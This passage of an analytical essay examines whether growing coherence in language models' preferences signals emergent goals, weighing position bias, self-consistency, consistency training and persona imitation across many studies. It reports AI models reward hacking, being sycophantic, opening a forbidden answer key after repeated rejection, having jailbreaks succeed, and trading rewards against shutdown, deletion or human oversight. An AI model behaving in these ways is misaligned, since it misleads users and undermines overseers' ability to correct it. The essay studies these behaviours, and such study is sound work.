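The finding on tedium has the same ambiguity. More capable models show a wider gap between how often they choose the short version of a tedious job and how often they choose the short version of a creative one. Suppose every model had the same slight dislike of tedium, worth 0.3 on the score scale, and no preference about the length of creative jobs. A model with $b=1$ would choose the short tedious job 57% of the time, and a model with $b=6$ would choose it 86% of the time. Both would choose the short creative job 50% of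 the time, so the gap would be wider for the second model even though both disliked tedium equally.

Another of their results counts against the simplest noise account, in which weak models have the strong models' ranking plus a lot of noise. On the GDPval tasks, weaker models' preferences tend to resemble those of other weak models, and stronger models' those of other strong ones. Under the noise account, two weak models should agree least of all, since noise would blur both rankings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two groups were trained differently, or that some preferences emerge only with capability. So the ranking itself probably changes as models improve. That could happen without any new goal, for instance if weak models all tend to pick the task with the more familiar wording.

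### How position bias makes cycles

If a model always picks the first option and a researcher lists every pair in alphabetical order, the model's choices will form a perfect alphabetical ranking with no cycles. If the researcher shuffles the order within each pair, the same model's choices will be effectively random, and a quarter of the triples will be cycles. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order, which is the sounder design, but it makes position bias show up as incoherence in their data.

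Most models have a weaker pull than that. Wang and colleagues estimated it for each model in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. A pull of 200 points means a model choosing between two equally attractive options picks the one in its favoured position about 76% of the time. On the GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B has a pull of 964 points towards the first option, or odds of 257 to 1.

We can add such a pull to the model with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and $b=6$, whose choices formed a cycle only 0.45% of the time. If we shuffle the order of the options, a pull of 200 points raises that rate to about 0.9%, and a pull of 964 points raises it to about 23%, nearly the rate for pure guessing. With the larger pull, the model still ranks the options as clearly as before, but its choices depend mostly on their position.

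Position bias seems to come from trouble keeping track of two long options at once, and is unlikely to be a preference for whichever option comes first. Llama 3.1 8B leans slightly towards the second option on the Quora-style questions but strongly towards the first on GDPval, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switches in the same direction. The bias also tends to be larger on GDPval, where the descriptions are longer. Wang and colleagues suspect that long texts give extra weight to whatever the model read first or last.

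Models that reason before they answer show less of this pull. On GDPval it averages 101 points for them, against 417 for models that answer straight away. The six weakest models in the study all answer without reasoning and the six strongest all have reasoning available, so part of the apparent effect of capability may come from reasoning before answering.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern on MMLU, which doesn't involve preferences. Larger models show much less position bias there, and adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduces it for almost every model. A five-word instruction presumably doesn't give a model new priorities, so if it makes the model's choices more orderly, the model is handling the question better.

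Capable models still have position bias. When Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B picked the same label almost every time. Position can decide the choice there because the options are otherwise the same. It matters less when the options differ greatly and the model can see the difference, so understanding the question better reduces its effect on ordinary questions.

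### What happens without the biased models

To check how much of their trend depends on this, Wang and colleagues dropped every model with a pull of 200 points or more. On the Quora-style questions, 14 models remain and the correlation weakens from −0.67 to −0.60. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and so gives less weight to extreme cases, is −0.43 with $p=0.13$, meaning a correlation at least this strong would appear about 13% of the time if there were no real trend. On GDPval, 13 models remain and the correlation is only −0.25, with $p=0.42$. The researchers accept that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the GDPval result.

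Position bias may not explain the whole GDPval trend. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.70 to 0.35, so the data are compatible with either a strong trend or none. The filter also removes four of the six weakest models, which makes a relationship with capability harder to detect.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless regard the unfiltered results as more representative. They argue that it shouldn't matter whether cycles come from position bias or from inconsistent utilities, since the preferences are "incoherent either way". This is right for some purposes. A trader who controlled the order of the options could lead a model with a strong position bias through a cycle of trades and take a penny at each step, so those cycles are worth counting when deciding whether to let a model spend money.

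But the reply doesn't help explain where the trend comes from. A model with a perfectly orderly ranking can still produce cycles because of where the options appear on the page. If stronger models produce fewer cycles because they are less swayed by position, their priorities may be no more unified than the weaker models'. In the same study, the researchers remove position bias before they compute rankings and preference strength, but leave it in when they count cycles.

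Like Mazeika and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster corrected for position by asking about every pair in both orders and combining the results. After this correction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no cycles in any of the scored triples, even though it almost always chose the same position when the two portfolios were identical. Across all twelve models, between 86% and 100% of the scored triples were consistent. Two of the 8-billion-parameter models reached 99%, ahead of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Small models can therefore have orderly preferences when the question is simple and position is corrected for. Size may still matter for harder questions, since portfolios with two numbers each are much easier to compare than GDPval tasks.

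Wang and colleagues could have kept all 20 models if they had run their pairs in both orders. Their preference-strength results, which already exclude position bias, suggest that some trend would have remained.

### Consistency where no preference is at stake

Both preference studies lack a baseline of neutral factual questions in the same format, which would show whether preferences become orderly faster than answers to factual questions do. For the GDPval experiment, researchers could show a model the same pairs of tasks and ask which description is longer, or which occupation employs more people.

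A fair test compares a model's preferences with factual questions that are similarly difficult and involve a similar number of options. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered the criminal records. In only 5% of cases, the model refused bail at first and then granted it when the record got worse. It was inconsistent far more often on forecasting questions. The researchers attributed this to the bail cases containing only a few facts, which let the model apply a simple rule. A baseline of easy factual questions would therefore make any set of preferences look inconsistent. The number of options matters because, as *Aligning with Logic* (2024) found, transitivity in models' pairwise judgements tends to fall as the set of items grows.

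The nearest existing substitute for such a baseline is research on whether models' forecasts and probabilities obey the rules of logic. Researchers can check whether two forecasts about 2035 are compatible without waiting to see what happens. If a model gives a 30% chance that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate, it should give a 70% chance that they won't.

Fluri and colleagues ran four checks of this kind. They tested whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to one, whether rewording a question left the forecast unchanged, and whether forecasts of quantities that can only move one way over time, such as the 100-metre record, did so. They also tested whether forecasts obeyed Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from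 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

On three of the four checks, the more capable model is far more consistent. The forecasts are about things like banana exports and Everest climbers, so a new goal seems unlikely to have produced the improvement.

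The same study contains an even clearer example of ability rising while the goal stays fixed. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that searches through possible continuations to estimate who is winning. Its estimate shouldn't change when someone mirrors the board and swaps the colours, or when a player makes the only legal move, yet it sometimes does. Fluri and colleagues increased the amount of search eightfold and changed nothing else, so the program's goal was still to win. The number of inconsistencies fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 because of the additional search alone.

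Later work on forecasting mostly agrees. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) applied ten logical checks to forecasting systems built on models from Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o1-preview. Each violation was scored by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. For example, if a system gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone can bet against both and profit whoever wins. This applies the argument from exploitation to beliefs. Systems that allowed less guaranteed profit tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62 on questions from prediction markets and 0.49 on questions drawn from news articles. The researchers attribute part of this to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

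The relationship was uneven, however. Results on a check of conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy on the market questions, while results on the check of opposites had a correlation of −0.36 on the news questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the check of opposites more than half the time, under a standard roughly as strict as failing a forecaster whose chances for the two parties add up to 110%. A forecaster can also pass some checks without knowing anything, since answering 50% to every question never produces a contradiction about opposites or rewordings. Consistent forecasts can therefore come from a simple rule as well as from understanding, and so can consistent preferences.

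Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models that had only learned to predict text and had no further training as assistants. They might tell a model that someone prefers reading social observers, then measure how far this shifted its probabilities for the person's favourite author from William Shakespeare towards Jane Austen. Bayes' theorem says how big the shift should be:

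$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two authors and $x$ is the new evidence. The left side is the change in the model's relative odds, and the right side compares the probabilities the model assigns to the evidence under each author. The researchers estimated both sides in separate runs and correlated them over 6,460 cases. The correlation was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with almost 15 billion parameters. Across all the models, it rose with size, closely following the logarithm of the parameter count ($r=0.906$).

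This seems to conflict with the small improvement on Bayes' rule that Fluri and colleagues found. Imran and colleagues suspect that the earlier measure penalised models for making confident predictions, which a correlation doesn't do. They cite their result and that of Mazeika and colleagues as evidence that both beliefs and preferences grow more coherent with scale, and warn that a system with coherent beliefs and preferences would behave more like an expected-utility maximiser. But the result also supports a more modest reading. If plain text predictors get better at keeping probabilities consistent as they grow, the same skill might also keep rankings consistent.

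Simple consistency checks no longer separate current models well. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models score excellently on whether their probabilities for the possible outcomes of a single event are consistent with each other. Models still fail under harder conditions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes that forecasting systems commonly break basic rules when they receive related questions separately, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and whether the same candidate will win by at least 5%.

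Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven frontier models problems in which they had to infer a hidden fact from records and then give probabilities that depended on it. An event's overall probability should equal the average of its probabilities under each possible version of the hidden fact, weighted by how likely each version is. GPT-6.1 Sol came closest, with a typical discrepancy of about two percentage points for an event near 50%, and Claude Opus 5.5 was next at about three. Within every model, answers with larger discrepancies tended to be further from the truth. Longer reasoning didn't help, since three less coherent models wrote roughly ten times as much before answering as the most coherent one.

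Consistency usually rises with capability even on questions that don't involve preferences, so we should expect some of the same rise on preference questions. We can't tell how much from these results, because they measure errors in probabilities. The preference studies measure cycles among choices, and we don't know how much improvement in one corresponds to a given improvement in the other.

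## Could a model be consistent because it tracks its earlier answers or was trained to agree with itself?

A model that has just chosen a kayak over a horse can see that choice in the conversation when answering the next question, and it may choose an answer that fits. Its developers may also have trained it to give the same answer however someone phrases the question. Either would make its answers more consistent even if it understood the options no better and had no goal.

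### Matching answers it can see

A language model computes each reply from its weights, which stay fixed during use, and from its context, the text it can read at that moment. If a researcher asks each question in a fresh context, with no earlier conversation, no answer can influence another. The probability of a whole set of answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ to questions $q_1,\dots,q_n$ is then a product of separate probabilities:

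$$P(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i\mid q_i)$$

In a single conversation, each factor becomes $P(a_i\mid q_1,a_1,\dots,q_{i-1},a_{i-1},q_i)$, because the model can also read everything that came before.

A model with no preferences could avoid contradicting itself by giving whatever answer its earlier answers imply and flipping a coin when they leave a question open. It would never produce a cycle within one conversation, but if each question were asked in a fresh context, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. Its ranking would also change between conversations, so across many of them it would choose each option in a pair about 50% of the time. Tracking earlier answers therefore can't explain the consistency of the answers that Mazeika and colleagues sampled independently.

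*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows how much a model's access to an earlier choice depends on the text in its context. The researchers told models to choose secretly from ten numbered options. The transcript was identical in every run, so the model's state was also identical and contained no particular choice. When the researchers instead wrote a secret choice into the context, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. Both models tested could also name the value behind the choice in all 160 cases.

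Fresh contexts are harder to guarantee for agents. A coding agent may take thousands of steps in one session with its earlier decisions still in context, and a memory tool can save notes from one session and load them into the next. Opening a new session with memory on doesn't remove the earlier answers. In everyday use, an agent might therefore seem to have steadier priorities than the same model does in fresh contexts.

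### Hiding answers and planting false ones

To measure tracking, researchers can ask the same items under three conditions and compare the results.

| Condition | If the model only tracks its answers | If a stable ranking drives its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every question in a fresh context | Many cycles | Few cycles |
| All questions in one conversation | Few cycles, but a new ranking each time | Few cycles and the same ranking each time |
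| A conversation with planted false "earlier answers" | Later answers fit the planted ones | Later answers return to the fresh-context ranking |

A stable ranking could still come from competence, training or imitation, so this comparison only shows how much tracking contributes.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tests how seeing an earlier answer to a factual question affects a model's next answer. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, chose between two latitudes for a city, then answered again, usually after reading advice from a fictional second model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". When it could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed it.

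When the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, the difference almost vanished. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it could see it and 31.3% when it couldn't, so it was not simply copying whatever answer appeared in the text. A question about a city's latitude doesn't involve preferences, so tracking its earlier answers can make a model look settled even where it has no goal to pursue. The hidden condition isn't quite a fresh context, though, because the prompt told the model that its original answer had been replaced and that it could change it, which may have encouraged some switching.

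In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,527 low-stakes choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and used only those on which a model gave the same answer to all seven rewordings. They then inserted an earlier turn in which the model seemed to have chosen the other option, and asked for a final answer. Their figures imply that Claude Opus 4.5 kept this planted answer in about two thirds of cases.

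So one false turn could usually override a preference that had survived seven rewordings. But the models' own preferences still mattered, since all eight models were much more likely to move away from a planted answer that contradicted their usual choice than from one that agreed with it. Both tracking and a standing preference seem to influence the answers, at least on trivial questions. The researchers chose trivial questions because a model might reject a planted remark about seizing power simply for being harmful. We therefore can't tell from this result how easily a planted answer would shift a preference about something serious.

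A planted answer also has to pass as the model's own. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had inserted text into its earlier turns, it detected between 9% and 35% of the planted answers that opposed its preferences, depending on their position. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether models recognised a planted answer, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. Forced-choice studies have an advantage because a reply of "A" or "B" has almost no style for the model to recognise.

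Telling a model to ignore what it said earlier doesn't reliably stop it from tracking those statements. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him in the same conversation. The researchers urged it to set the essay aside and give its true attitude, but its ratings still shifted towards what it had written. They shifted more when the researchers had told it that it could choose which side to argue. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) asked factual questions, told models to disregard earlier claims, and found no clear effect from showing a model its own correct first answer. Accuracy rose by about 6 points in two models and fell by about 20 in a third, but with only 31 to 46 cases per model, none of these differences was statistically significant after correction.

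A model sometimes tracks its earlier answers by mistake. According to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), earlier replies interfered with about 14% of later turns in a set of conversations. Most often, the model stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had tried to correct it, which an observer could easily mistake for firmness.

### Drift over long conversations

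If tracking its earlier answers were enough to keep a model's values stable, we would expect those values to become more fixed as a conversation went on. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers prompted models to express high or low benevolence in the first turn and then asked 100 questions from a values questionnaire, repeating each conversation 50 times. The prompt's effect gradually faded towards neutral, so the early answers did not keep the later ones consistent with them, even though they were part of the same conversation.

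*Model vs. User* (2026) found a similar decline when nobody had steered the model. The model expressed its values strongly in the first reply and more mildly later, as the user pushed against them. But drift may not continue forever. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models strayed from a user's original request, and found that the drift levelled off and that reminders of the goal reduced it. Tracking earlier answers might therefore sustain some consistency over a long conversation, especially with repeated reminders of the earlier commitment.

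Evidence is mixed on whether coding sessions make models drift from their usual assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured this drift using three models' activations and found that coding conversations stayed stable, while conversations about therapy and philosophy often caused drift. But *ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift in some models during far longer coding sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long. The drift mostly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, which may matter little for the code. Compacting the session, which replaces the full history with a shorter version, didn't reliably undo the drift, so it is no substitute for starting with a fresh context.

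Another drawback of fresh contexts is that they only test a model at the start of a conversation. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) rejected Gemma 3 27B's work up to seven times and then gave it a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections and 49% of the time after seven neutral replies. A questionnaire given in fresh contexts would miss this change. A model with one set of priorities for every situation shouldn't show the change unless the rejections altered which action best served those priorities.

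### Training a model to agree with itself

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a way to train consistency directly. It has four steps:

1. Take an ordinary prompt, such as a multiple-choice question.
2. Save the model's own answer to it.
3. Add an irrelevant cue to the prompt, such as a user's remark that they like one of the wrong answers.
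4. Train the model to give the saved answer to the altered prompt.

No one has to supply the correct answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this method on newer models, along with a version that trains the model's activations instead of its words. The second version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{altered}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{ordinary}})\rVert^2\right]$$

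where $h$ is the activation at word position $t$ and layer $l$, $\theta$ is the weights during training and $\theta_0$ is the weights before it. The average covers only the stretch of text at the end that the two prompts share.

Both versions reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The word-based version also made Gemini 2.5 Flash much harder to jailbreak, or trick into answering a disguised harmful request. The success rate of one set of jailbreak attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful.

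This training teaches a model to give matching answers to two versions of one question, but it doesn't make the model's answers to different questions consistent with each other. A model with a preference cycle would learn to repeat the cycle whatever cue someone adds.

The training could still improve a coherence score by removing noise, as could methods that select among a model's own answers. One such method draws three answers, keeps the one the model gave the highest probability, and trains on it. Suppose a model ranks three options and picks the higher-ranked one in each pair 60% of the time. The method keeps the lower-ranked option only if all three draws pick it, which happens $0.4^3 = 6.4\%$ of the time, so the higher-ranked option makes up 93.6% of the training answers. If the model learned to match those proportions, the rate of cycles among the three options would fall from 24%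 to 6% with no change in its ranking.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) notes that the developers of Llama and Qwen 2.5, two model families in the Mazeika study, already used training that samples several answers and selects among them. Such training may have contributed to the trend, but this is only a possibility because developers can select answers for reasons other than self-agreement.

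Africa and Mani also tested how consistency training affects existing habits by applying seven methods to 108 models they had trained to misbehave. Reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, fell in 63% of runs, while sycophancy fell in only 25%. They suggest that the training suppresses habits that vary from one prompt to the next and strengthens those that are already stable. This also explains the apparent conflict with Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually gave good answers to ordinary prompts. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic on ordinary prompts, so the training often copied the fault.

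If a model has several contextual values, this kind of training could therefore make each one steadier without merging them into one goal. It could also make a model steadier in ways that tracking its earlier answers can't. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to respond calmly after repeated rejection, and its signs of frustration over 20 turns fell almost to zero. Three activation-based versions of the training increased those signs.

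### Comparing checkpoints

Fresh contexts can't control for consistency training, because its effects are in the weights. Researchers would need to compare copies of the same model saved before and after that training. They would also need a third copy given a similar amount of further training without the consistency target, since any extra training can change a model.

Chua and colleagues included such a copy. Planting a wrong answer in GPT-3.5's own turn made it choose that answer 33 percentage points more often than usual. The increase was 32 points after the control training and 25 after consistency training. Training the model to ignore a user's opinion barely changed its position bias, one of the main sources of preference cycles. When it judged which of two responses was better, swapping their order changed its verdict 51% of the time before consistency training and 49% after.

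*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect in a different model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which switched to the planted answer more often after consistency training on another cue. Training a model to agree with itself across prompts may therefore sometimes strengthen its tendency to match earlier answers. The training also made models less likely to mention a cue that had swayed them, so their written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to whether they were tracking their earlier answers.

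None of these studies fitted a utility model before and after training. Researchers could do this by giving the same preference questions and comparable factual questions, each in a fresh context, to a model before training, after consistency training and after control training. If consistency training made both kinds of answer more orderly and control training made neither more orderly, we would have good reason to think that consistency training produces at least part of the coherence. Some open models, such as OLMo, have checkpoints from several stages of training, but each stage changes more than self-consistency.

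Comparing checkpoints over long conversations requires another precaution, because each checkpoint writes different replies and then reads them. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the original Gemma and its retrained versions the same conversation histories, so any difference in behaviour came from the weights. One version, trained on plainly narrated solutions to maths problems and on finding planted errors, misbehaved 48% of the time after seven rejections, compared with 65% for the original. Most of this difference also appeared after neutral histories, which suggests that the training improved the model's behaviour in general and did little to change its response to rejection.

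## Could the coherence belong to a human-like character that the model imitates?

A model that answers every question in a fresh context, without having been trained for consistency, might still be coherent because it plays a coherent character. A model that predicts text better makes fewer mistakes in playing that character, so the character's preferences look more consistent, whether or not the model has preferences of its own.

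*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots in terms of role play, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) also discusses this idea. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preferences. Gilg and colleagues write that, by default, a typical chatbot responds by predicting what a helpful AI assistant would say, and they call this default character the Assistant.

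Imitation competes with a unified goal as an explanation of the model's consistency, because a ranking that belongs only to the Assistant would poorly predict what the model does when prompted to play another character.

The imitated character and the unified goal stop being competing explanations if the character is permanent. Suppose a model played the same character in every conversation and task, no prompt could dislodge it, and the model acted on the character's priorities whenever it had tools. Those priorities would then guide its choices in every situation, as a unified goal does. The goal would still be a goal even if it came from imitating people. Whether the two explanations differ therefore depends on how easily the character can be dislodged and whether its preferences affect what the model does.

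### Human habits in the answers

A model that imitates people should also pick up their less rational habits. Mazeika and colleagues' study contains a possible example. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months, and worked out how much each model discounts the future. An agent with steady priorities over time would usually discount exponentially, so that a dollar $n$ months away is worth $\delta^n$ dollars now for some fixed $\delta$ below 1. People tend to discount hyperbolically, closer to

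$$D(n)=\frac{1}{1+kn}$$

This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, which can make someone change their mind as time passes. With $k=0.1$, $1,090 in a month is worth about $991 now, so the person takes $1,000 today. If both sums are five years further off, the $1,090 is worth about $154 now and the $1,000 about $143, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the five years are up, they will switch back to the $1,000.

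GPT-4o's choices followed the hyperbolic curve closely, and across models the hyperbolic fit improved with capability while the exponential fit got worse. We would expect this if better models were better at answering like people. But one option was always $1,000 now, so the experiment couldn't detect a model reversing its choice, and the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

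Models also seem to avoid the kinds of tasks that people avoid. Wang and colleagues argue that imitation of a helpful assistant can't easily explain why capable models avoid tedious work, since a helpful assistant would convert 160 temperatures without complaint. But a character assembled from human writing could be helpful and still find the conversions dull. Such a character could also explain their finding that models strongly avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, since many people avoid those questions too. Wang and colleagues didn't collect human choices on the same tasks, so we can't check how close the resemblance is.

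### Why capable models agree with each other

If models learn their characters from much the same text, their rankings should be similar. Mazeika and colleagues compared every pair of models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional, and found that more capable models were more alike. They also compared each model with the four closest to it in MMLU accuracy, and found that the spread between their scores shrank as accuracy rose. They suggested that overlapping training text is the cause, but didn't test this.

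Wang and colleagues also found that different models made similar choices between tasks. For the ten categories of question, the median rank correlation between pairs of models was about 0.79. Explaining concepts ranked high, while giving ethical judgements and recommending products ranked low. For the nine sectors of professional work, the correlations were typically 0.5 to 0.6, and several pairs were near zero or slightly negative. With only nine sectors, a correlation of 0.55 between two models could easily be chance, although the pattern across 190 pairs is more informative.

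Some of this convergence would happen even if the models' underlying rankings never moved closer together. Noise hides agreement. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of the variation in two models' scores that reflect their stable rankings, then the correlation we observe is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_1q_2}$$

Suppose the true correlation is always 0.8. Two weak models with $q=0.4$ will appear to correlate at 0.32, and two strong models with $q=0.9$ at 0.72. The models' values would appear to converge when the models had only become less noisy.

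Convergence therefore fits both imitation and better understanding. It fits less well with each model developing its own goals, which we would expect to make their rankings diverge. Someone who believes in emergent goals can reply that developers use similar training methods, so the goals would be similar too. That reply seems reasonable, but it makes convergence weak evidence about whether models have goals at all.

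Wang and colleagues also gave models free time, and how much the models agreed depended on whether they had tools. When they could only write, 336 of 400 essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. When they had a computer and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made mathematical visualisations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A shared literary character would explain the essays better than the computer sessions. Differences in ability complicate the comparison, since weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often got confused by the tools and quit early.

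### Changing the character

The most direct control is to give the model a different character and measure its preferences again. Gilg and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model two tasks from a pool of 6,000 and had it choose which one to complete. The pool included ordinary chat requests, maths problems and harmful requests. They fitted a utility model to Gemma's choices as the Assistant, then repeated the process for six other characters, each defined by a paragraph of instructions. These included a mathematician with no patience for open-ended questions, a slacker, a contrarian, and a man named Damien Kross who enjoys other people's suffering.

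The rankings changed a great deal. No two characters' scores correlated above 0.51, and Kross's had a slightly negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.146). These figures exaggerate how much a typical change of character matters, because the researchers picked characters whose preferences differed. Telling the model "You are a helpful assistant" barely changed its scores, which had a correlation of 0.975 with those it gave without the instruction.

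Much smaller edits also worked. The researchers wrote a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence to make the character either fascinated or bored by a subject. They then used activations to estimate which of 50 tasks had gained most from the change. The task matching the edited sentence came first in 36 of 40 comparisons.

This is what imitation predicts, and it counts against the idea that the Assistant's ranking is a fixed set of priorities the model brings to every situation. The imitation account also predicts that each character's choices will be about as orderly as they would be in real life. A good imitation of an indecisive person should produce more preference cycles than one of a decisive person. Counting cycles for each character would test this. Gilg and colleagues' data contain a hint that order varies with the character, since the scores were easiest to predict from activations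 for the slacker and hardest for the contrarian.

The test wouldn't rule out one kind of unified goal. A model whose only priority was to do whatever the prompt asked would also change its ranking with every new character. But forced-choice studies measure the ranking, not that priority, so high coherence on the questionnaire would still be no evidence of it.

### Do the character's preferences do any work?

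Mazeika and colleagues could read utilities from activations but didn't show that models use them to choose. Gilg and colleagues tested this by changing the activations. They trained a linear probe to predict the Assistant's scores, which gave them a direction in the activations that tracks how much the Assistant favours a task. They then added this direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from the activations for the other's.

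Gemma chose the targeted task about 1% of the time with the strongest push against it and about 99% of the time with the strongest push in its favour. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The Assistant's direction also worked on the other six characters, raising how often they chose the targeted task from about 5% to 95% on average. It could make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so it probably isn't just a signal for obeying the character description.

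So a character's preferences can be more than a pattern in its words. Something like an evaluation of each task affects what Gemma does next, and different characters share part of the mechanism behind it. The probe trained on the Assistant predicted Kross's preferences with a correlation of 0.243, although the two characters' actual preferences were slightly negatively correlated. The mechanism seems to track roughly what the current character would favour.

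Some writers picture all the characters as masks worn by one underlying agent. If that agent has preferences, we might expect traces of them whichever character is speaking. Gilg and colleagues looked for such traces by training a probe on one character and applying it to another. The probe's predictions leaned towards the preferences of the character it was trained on, and were closer to them than to the Assistant's in 28 of 30 cases. After the researchers accounted for both characters' preferences, what remained of the predictions was slightly closer to the mathematician's preferences than to the Assistant's.

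They conclude that there is no clear preference underlying all the characters. Their test is good evidence that the Assistant doesn't underlie the other characters, but it could have missed an underlying agent whose preferences didn't resemble those of any of the seven.

The same steering method produced no comparable swing in the larger Qwen 3.5 122B. The researchers also trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights using 1,485 examples. Probes barely transferred between this character and the Assistant, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the Assistant's probe carried some information about all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may use the same machinery for different characters, while a larger one has room to keep them separate.

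If training can build a separate set of preferences into the weights, a character need not depend on its prompt. This moves closer to a case where imitation and a unified goal are compatible explanations. Researchers would still have to show that the trained character keeps controlling the model's behavior when a prompt calls for a different one.

### Before a model becomes an assistant

A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, so it has no single default character. Comparing it with its post-trained version could show where the ranking comes from. Wang and colleagues list the lack of this comparison as a limitation of their study, and Mazeika and colleagues tested only chat models.

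The comparison would need several characters, so researchers could open the prompt as a conversation with an AI assistant, a survey of farmers or an interview with a nurse, then ask the same forced-choice questions each time. If the ranking comes from pretraining, the base model should give roughly the same answers as the post-trained model when the prompt is a conversation with an assistant. Its answers as a farmer or a nurse should be different but still orderly, and larger base models should answer more coherently as all three characters. If the ranking comes from post-training, the base model's answers as an assistant should form a different ranking or hardly any ranking at all.

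The second result wouldn't by itself show that the model has a goal, because post-training might only define the assistant character more clearly. Researchers would also need to test whether the post-trained model's ranking changed less when it was prompted to be someone else.

Skill at the format could distort the comparison, since base models often continue a question with more questions instead of answering "A" or "B". One remedy is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the two letters. Another is to put a few worked examples in the prompt, but these should be factual, because examples of preferences would influence the preferences being measured. Imran and colleagues found earlier that base models' belief updates become more coherent with size, which is a reason to expect some coherence in their preferences too, but measuring how much would require questions about preferences.

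### Choices that no human faces

People have written a lot about money and holidays, but none of them has experienced losing half the processors they run on. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tried to get past imitation by asking models about consequences that only an AI could face. A model had to pick 1, 2 or 3 and would receive that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as a shutdown, a chance of deletion, less computing power or a period of human oversight. Another version had no penalty, but choosing 2 earned the model free time.

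The researchers varied the size of each consequence from 0 to 10 and asked every question 50 times at each level. A model that weighs the points against the penalty should give up the points more often as the penalty grows. They tested eight models on six consequences and sorted the 48 resulting sets of responses by how strongly and smoothly they changed.

| Model | Coherent trade-off | Weak trade-off | No trade-off |
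|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 6 |

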